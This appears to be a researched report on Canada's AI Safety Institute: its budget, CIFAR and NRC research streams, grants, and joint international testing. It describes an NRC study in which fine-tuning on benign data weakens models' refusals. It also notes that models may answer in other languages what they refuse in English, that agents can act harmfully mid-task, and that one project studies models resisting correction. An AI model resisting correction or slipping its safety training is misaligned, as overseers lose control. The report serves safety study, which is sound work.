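The idea of a Canadian safety institute followed similar plans in Britain and the United States, which both announced institutes in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, said at the summit that he was interested in one too. The federal budget of April 2024 provided $50 million over five years for the institute, about 2 percent of a $2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing.

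The same budget gave the NRC $100 million over five years for AI Assist, a new part of IRAP. Small and medium-sized firms can apply for help building AI into their main products or services, or developing and testing new AI technology. The program focuses on generative AI and deep learning. It supported more than 325 projects in its first year, according to the NRC's 2024–25 results, but that figure does not show how much of the $100 million firms have received. One award in the NRC's *AI ASSIST PILOT* record was $75,000 for a prototype platform to make large logistics companies more efficient. If every award were that size, 325 projects would cost about $24 million, though a single pilot is a poor guide to the average. AI Assist is separate from CAISI and has twice its original budget.

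Champagne launched CAISI in Montreal on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes the institute's task as improving understanding of the risks from advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them, and mentions disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. CAISI would also work with foreign institutes through the International Network, which first met in San Francisco later that month.

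A senior official told Hemmadi that CAISI would test AI models, but that the government had not decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to models before their release. Eight major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute check their models before launch, but it later had trouble getting access to them. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* notes that CAISI would have no regulatory authority to demand access. The government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had stalled in a parliamentary committee.

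People also disagreed about what CAISI should study. Melika Carroll of the Toronto AI company Cohere wanted it to focus on real-world risks. She argued that start-ups would be more willing to spend time on tests of privacy, security and bias because their customers care about these. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, also considered bias and disinformation urgent but said CAISI could not ignore the possibility that AI threatens human existence.

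### How the work is divided

ISED's CAISI office oversees the research agenda, coordinates policy and deals with foreign partners. ISED pays CIFAR for its research stream through a contribution agreement, a contract that sets conditions on money for an outside organization. Because the NRC is part of the government, ISED engages it for its stream through a memorandum of understanding instead.

Government priorities determine the topics in the government-directed stream. The launch announcement gives two examples, cybersecurity and joint projects with other countries' safety institutes. NRC scientists lead the work, sometimes with partners in Canada or abroad. By late 2025 this stream had 13 projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI. The briefing is dated September but describes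 events in November. It mentions deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous AI agents and ways of evaluating models, but doesn't name individual projects or give their budgets. NRC scientists can publish their findings, but the briefing doesn't have enough detail to match a paper to its project or cost.

In the investigator-led stream, scientists propose the topics and CIFAR decides which to fund. Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto direct the program, with advice from a research council that had nine other members when CIFAR announced it. Those members came from the three AI institutes, the University of British Columbia and the NRC, so the NRC helps advise this stream too. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Mila's Yoshua Bengio, informed the program's first topics. University and institute researchers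 do most of the work. CIFAR publishes project titles, researchers' names and award amounts, which makes this stream much easier to follow from outside.

CIFAR's share of the original $50 million is $27 million. The remaining $23 million has to cover the NRC's projects, the ISED office and any other costs over five years, so the NRC receives less than $23 million. Neither the launch announcement nor the ministerial briefing gives the NRC's share, and there appears to be no public figure for it.

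### CIFAR's awards up to 2026

CIFAR made its first safety awards in June 2025, to ten Catalyst projects, which are meant for risky ideas with a large potential benefit. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported the awards. In November it added two Solution Networks, larger teams that have two years to turn research into usable tools. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, put the total for these 12 projects at $2.4 million. CIFAR then made two more rounds of awards in early 2026:

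| Date | Awards | Amount for each project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst projects | $100,000 | $1 million |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | $700,000 over two years | $1.4 million |
| February 2026 | 4 alignment projects | $165,000 for one year | $660,000 |
| March 2026 | 8 Catalyst projects | More than $125,000 on average | More than $1 million |

One of the networks is building a free tool to help courts spot evidence faked with AI. Its directors want the tool to indicate when its result is uncertain, because a wrong answer could help send someone to jail. The other network studies Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models often wrongly label it toxic or offensive, a problem close to the NRC's own research on abusive posts. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC) helps pay for the Pidgin network (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR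 launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*), so not all of the $2.4 million necessarily comes from CAISI.

The February projects concern alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They are part of an international effort led by Britain's AI Security Institute, and CIFAR may extend them for a second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have about a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. Jiang plans to apply statistical methods that researchers already use for other rare events. Linglong Kong is leading another project, on whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists the correction.

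*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the March awards, which went to projects with a stronger basis in the social sciences and humanities. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik will compare voters who talk to a chatbot once with voters who return to it several times, to see whether familiarity makes its political arguments more persuasive. Victoria Lemieux and colleagues will test a way for Indigenous communities to oversee AI themselves. Jesse Perla and colleagues are working out how to certify AI for particular professional roles, such as those in health care or finance.

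About 16 months after the launch, these four rounds had funded 24 projects for slightly more than $4 million, about 15 percent of CIFAR's $27 million. Total spending is higher because the $27 million also helps the three institutes hire scientists to work on safety.

### The case for each stream

Some safety research is difficult to do outside government. For example, a study of weaknesses in a department's computer systems may depend on information that a university team could not see or publish. The NRC has a cybersecurity laboratory in Fredericton and a room with secret-level security, and its Digital Technologies Research Centre already does most of its paid work for other departments. The government can also assign an urgent problem to the NRC even if no professor has proposed it. Foreign safety institutes may be more willing to share sensitive results with another government's laboratory,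 although that depends on the agreement between them. The expertise gained from this work stays with scientists whom departments can consult again.

Limited capacity is a weakness of this approach. In its 2025 evaluation, the National Research Council of Canada found that the Digital Technologies Research Centre was working on too many projects in too many areas. Competition from private employers had caused long delays in hiring, and the centre had no firm plan to replace its aging equipment. These problems matter more for advanced AI than for the NRC's earlier word lists, because tests of large models can require a lot of computing. Outside funding lets CAISI use expertise that the centre lacks, in fields such as law, economics and sociology.

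Independence matters most when a finding is unwelcome. University researchers can criticize the government's use of AI, or study a risk that ministers consider unimportant, more easily than NRC scientists can. NRC scientists work for the government, and their managers have a financial reason to keep ISED satisfied because the centre's plan for finding new revenue mentions CAISI work. This does not mean that NRC scientists would hide a bad result, but publishing project names, methods and negative findings would make it easier to check whether they had.

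CIFAR's stream has its own conflicts of interest. Canada's AI research community is small, and the institutes with members on the research council also employ many of the award recipients. Three of the four alignment projects have leaders who already hold CIFAR chairs. Small grants also suit questions that a few researchers can answer in a year or two, while testing each new generation of models requires permanent staff. CIFAR chooses its own projects but depends on ISED for the money.

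## The council's AI safety work since November 2024

Outsiders can identify very few of the 13 AI safety projects that the NRC had started for CAISI by late 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's ministerial briefing gives only general subjects, such as deepfake detection and safe robotic automation, and CAISI's web page still had no list of projects in July 2026.

In its 2024–25 annual results, the NRC reported contributing to international AI safety work on multilingual model evaluation, risk mitigation and deepfake detection. Matching its other research to the 13 projects by subject alone would be unreliable. For example, the NRC worked with Polytechnique Montréal and industry partners on a welding robot that can operate safely beside people. It reported this as manufacturing research, although the subject resembles safe robotic automation.

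Acknowledgements in published papers are better evidence. The 2025 study of fine-tuning by Fraser and colleagues includes a statement that the NRC conducted it on behalf of CAISI, so it is the clearest public example of the stream's work. *When Detection Fails* (2025), on AI-generated social media posts that pass for human writing, also fits the list of subjects. However, its acknowledgement lists the Department of National Defence as the funder, so it should not count as a CAISI project without other evidence.

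### Testing the safety tests

Kathleen Fraser, Isar Nejadgholi, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Hillary Dawkins carried out the fine-tuning study. All but Dawkins had worked on the NRC's earlier studies of bias or abusive language. The team wanted to reduce the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety training, but first they had to find out whether they could measure that damage reliably.

The team used two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, and two public collections of general questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 question-answer pairs and no questions about safety. The team trained each model on each collection five times, using a different random seed each time to vary the chance elements of training. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and the team saved a copy of the model after every epoch. This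 produced 100 fine-tuned copies, and a further experiment with Llama produced 50 more.

The team tested the copies with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. It has ten requests in each of 44 categories, including insults, terrorism, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. A model's harmfulness score is the share of requests it fulfils, from 0 to 1. Another language model judged the answers. In earlier tests by the benchmark's developers, its agreement with human judges was 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

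Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially for both models on both collections, although none of the training material was meant to be harmful. The team then examined how much the score depended on details that researchers often ignore, including temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next word.

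| What the team varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in five repeats of the test | The model and its settings | Scores still varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals |
| The random seed used in fine-tuning | The data and training settings | Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case |
| The temperature, set to 0 or 0.7 | The fine-tuned models | Llama models scored higher on average at 0.7, while Mistral models showed no clear effect |
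| The training answers, written by people or by Llama itself | The questions and training procedure | Llama's own answers led to much lower harmfulness scores |

The range of 0.73 to 0.82 came from Llama models after four epochs on Dolly. The difference between the two ends is about 40 of the 440 requests. A researcher who trained one model the usual way and another with a new safety method could find a gap of that size even if the method had no effect.

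Fraser and colleagues conclude that the content or format of the new answers is probably the main cause of the decline in safety. When Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, its safety declined much less, and on the Dolly questions it even became slightly safer after the first epoch. The procedure was the same in both cases. This comparison was needed because fine-tuning changes a model's internal numbers whatever the data, and the team also compressed the models to save memory, either of which might have reduced safety.

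A score based on refusals also leaves out how harmful an answer is. One test prompt asked for insults to use against a mother-in-law over her politics. The fine-tuned Llama replied with a harmless remark about the economy, while the fine-tuned Mistral gave a list of abuse. The judge counted both as fulfilling the request, but a separate Google tool that estimates toxicity from 0 to 1 scored them 0.040 and 0.899 respectively. The same Llama model also responded differently to one racist request across runs, scolding the user in one and complying in the next.

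The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's online interface, and the model's harmfulness score fell. The researchers suspected that OpenAI was applying extra safeguards, which they welcomed, but they could not separate the effect of those safeguards from that of fine-tuning. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test requests asked for political persuasion. They could not resolve the problem before their deadline, so they dropped those ten requests. To limit costs, they compared several fine-tuned versions only on Alpaca, where a training run cost US$17.42, compared with US$37.95 on Dolly.

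The findings come from small models, one benchmark and tests in English. Fraser and colleagues say they used small models because they had limited computing power, and larger models may behave differently. Their practical advice depends less on the models tested. They recommend repeating each test, reporting all the settings and measuring usefulness as well as safety, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. CAISI discussed reporting in its first blog post, "What information should AI evaluators share?", in July 2026.

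### Joint tests with other countries

Governments face the same measurement problem when they compare tests across borders. CAISI helped found what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members come from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

According to Carleton University's speaker profile of Kathleen Fraser, she was in the NRC delegation to the network's first meeting in 2024. She then took part in a joint testing exercise that network members presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025.

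*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise that tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with Canada among the other participants, although the Canadian ministerial briefing names only Singapore and Britain as leaders. Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. NRC scientists very likely did some of this work, given the NRC's reported work on multilingual evaluation and Fraser's part in the Paris exercise, but the public accounts do not show who prepared or checked the tests in each language.

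The exercise was partly meant to develop a better shared method. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, so testing only in English can make it seem safer than it is. Testing in more languages also introduces errors, because a translation can make a request milder or harder to understand, and an automatic judge may work less well in Telugu than in English. If a model scores worse in Telugu, researchers have to rule out both explanations before attributing the result to its safety training. Repeating the tests, as Fraser and colleagues recommend, would reduce random variation but would not correct a bad translation.

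The network has also run joint tests of AI agents, which are systems that answer questions and also carry out tasks with software tools. Agents are harder to grade because they can do something harmful at one step and still give a harmless final answer. The ministerial briefing lists agents among the subjects of the 13 projects but does not connect any of those projects to the joint tests.

Canada has a larger role in the network's work on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video generated by AI. It leads this research track with Australia, and the network published a research agenda for it in July 2025. CAISI is particularly concerned with impersonation and fraud. The NRC has expertise in detecting deepfakes, and Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko have published a review of methods for detecting AI-generated text. Neither CAISI's web page nor the briefing credits the NRC with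 helping to write the agenda. CAISI's work in this area also includes a CIFAR project on faked court evidence.

Canada and Australia have since signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety* lists exchanges of information on risks and testing methods, joint research, and support for international guidelines on evaluation. The two countries will cooperate through their safety institutes, which could bring the NRC more joint projects. CAISI also signed a $1 million partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2025. CIFAR manages the Canadian research in that partnership, so its four alignment projects are not part of the NRC's stream.

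CAISI also has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, the Toronto AI company. NRC president Mitch Davies told the Standing Committee on Science and Research in June 2026 that the NRC works with Cohere on projects in responsible AI. He did not say whether these were CAISI projects.

### New money and spending cuts

The national AI strategy of June 2026 gives CAISI another $50 million but does not specify the NRC's share. CAISI's original $50 million budget left little for the government-directed stream. Even if the NRC had received all the money that did not go to CIFAR, it would have had an average of $4.6 million a year, about a fifth of what its Digital Technologies Research Centre spent in 2023–24.

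The new funding comes as the NRC is making cuts under a federal spending review. In its plan for 2026–27, the council expects to reduce spending by $95.3 million that year, $127.1 million the next and $190.6 million in 2028–29. The last figure is about a tenth of its planned spending for 2026–27. It also expects to eliminate about 510 positions, or 11 percent of the staff it had in 2024–25, including 28 executive posts.

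The agency has closed some research teams. Davies told the committee that it had given notice to 180 employees and found other positions within the NRC for 24 of them. Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli asked which areas had lost jobs. Davies replied that the NRC had looked for research that lacked a large enough team or fitted its strategic plan less well, and that it had ended some work it had done for many years. He did not name the areas in that answer, so it does not show whether any AI teams were affected.

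AI research may have been relatively safe from cuts. The NRC's strategic plan includes digital and quantum technologies among its four research areas, and the agency intends to continue research on trustworthy and secure AI for health, defence and public safety. It also expects later cuts to fall more heavily on management and corporate services than the first round did. But a priority area can still lose staff, and the safety projects depend on a few specialists.

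Those specialists may also have other work. The NRC is starting a Challenge program called AI for Productivity, one of three new programs as eight others end. It will apply the agency's AI expertise to manufacturing, clean technology and agriculture, with the aim of measurably raising productivity. Some projects may need safety testing, but safety is not the program's main purpose. Davies said the government had also committed $996.2 million to the NRC for defence research and innovation, nearly ten times CAISI's two budgets combined.

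### Criticisms and replies

The emphasis on adoption is federal policy. CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) reported that governments around the world were turning from AI safety towards wider use of AI. Canada's government planned to put AI's economic potential first when it hosted the G7 summit that June. The NRC's priorities for 2026–27 are defence, housing, industrial growth, and research for academic and business partners, which is consistent with this shift.

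ISED replies that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, so safety research supports adoption. The 2026 strategy partly backs up that argument. Besides the money for CAISI, it includes plans for a certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products, renewed funding for AI standards, and new laws on privacy and online safety, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The argument is weaker when safety and adoption conflict, for instance if a test suggests that a department should delay a system it wants to use.

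CAISI's lack of regulatory power is also a government decision, and the NRC cannot change it. According to Research Money, CAISI's role is to fund research and inform policy. Much of this research does not require legal power, and Fraser and colleagues got their main results from models that anyone can download. Their trouble with GPT-4o-mini shows the disadvantage of lacking such power, since they had to use the same service as ordinary customers and could not see what OpenAI had changed. The OECD says CAISI's work includes evaluating frontier models, the most advanced systems. Thorough evaluations of closed models depend on the developer's cooperation. An agreement such as the one with Cohere may provide it, but signing one is voluntary.

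The small budget seems less of a problem if CAISI can rely on staff and equipment that the government already has, as ISED intended. The NRC's digital centre, for example, has its own high-performance computing system, Beatrix. But this arrangement makes CAISI vulnerable to cuts elsewhere in the NRC, and existing resources are limited. In the fine-tuning study, the researchers could not afford to test larger models, and the difference between a $17 and a $38 training run affected what they tested.

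ISED and the NRC share responsibility for the lack of published detail. Some projects may involve security weaknesses or information from foreign partners that they cannot release. Others may be unfinished, since the briefing describes the 13 projects as work CAISI had started. Neither reason explains why they have not published a list of titles and partners for the less sensitive projects. CIFAR publishes this information even for grants of $100,000. At CAISI's launch, the Government of Canada said the institute's projects would include guidance on addressing AI risks. CAISI published its first blog post almost 20 months later.

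Other criticism concerns the NRC itself. The outside reviewers for its 2025 evaluation praised its language researchers' publication record but wanted the digital centre to concentrate on the most relevant fields. Davies told the committee that the agency as a whole was narrowing its research to have more impact, which fits that advice. At the June 2026 hearing, Bloc Québécois MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas questioned the agency's influence, noting that the government had set up advisory bodies in the NRC's priority fields without giving it a seat. Davies replied that the NRC is part of the government and can advise departments directly. When the MP asked about the AI and quantum advisory councils together, Davies answered only about quantum. He had said earlier that the NRC works closely with ISED on AI.

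The 2025 evaluation covers the years up to March 2024, before CAISI existed, so it does not assess the NRC's safety work. The NRC's *Departmental evaluation plan 2025-26 to 2029-30* includes the Digital Technologies program and AI Assist, the NRC's AI funding for smaller firms, but has no separate evaluation of CAISI. A future review of the digital centre could cover the safety projects. ISED would be the more natural body to review CAISI as a whole, because it leads the institute and funds both streams.
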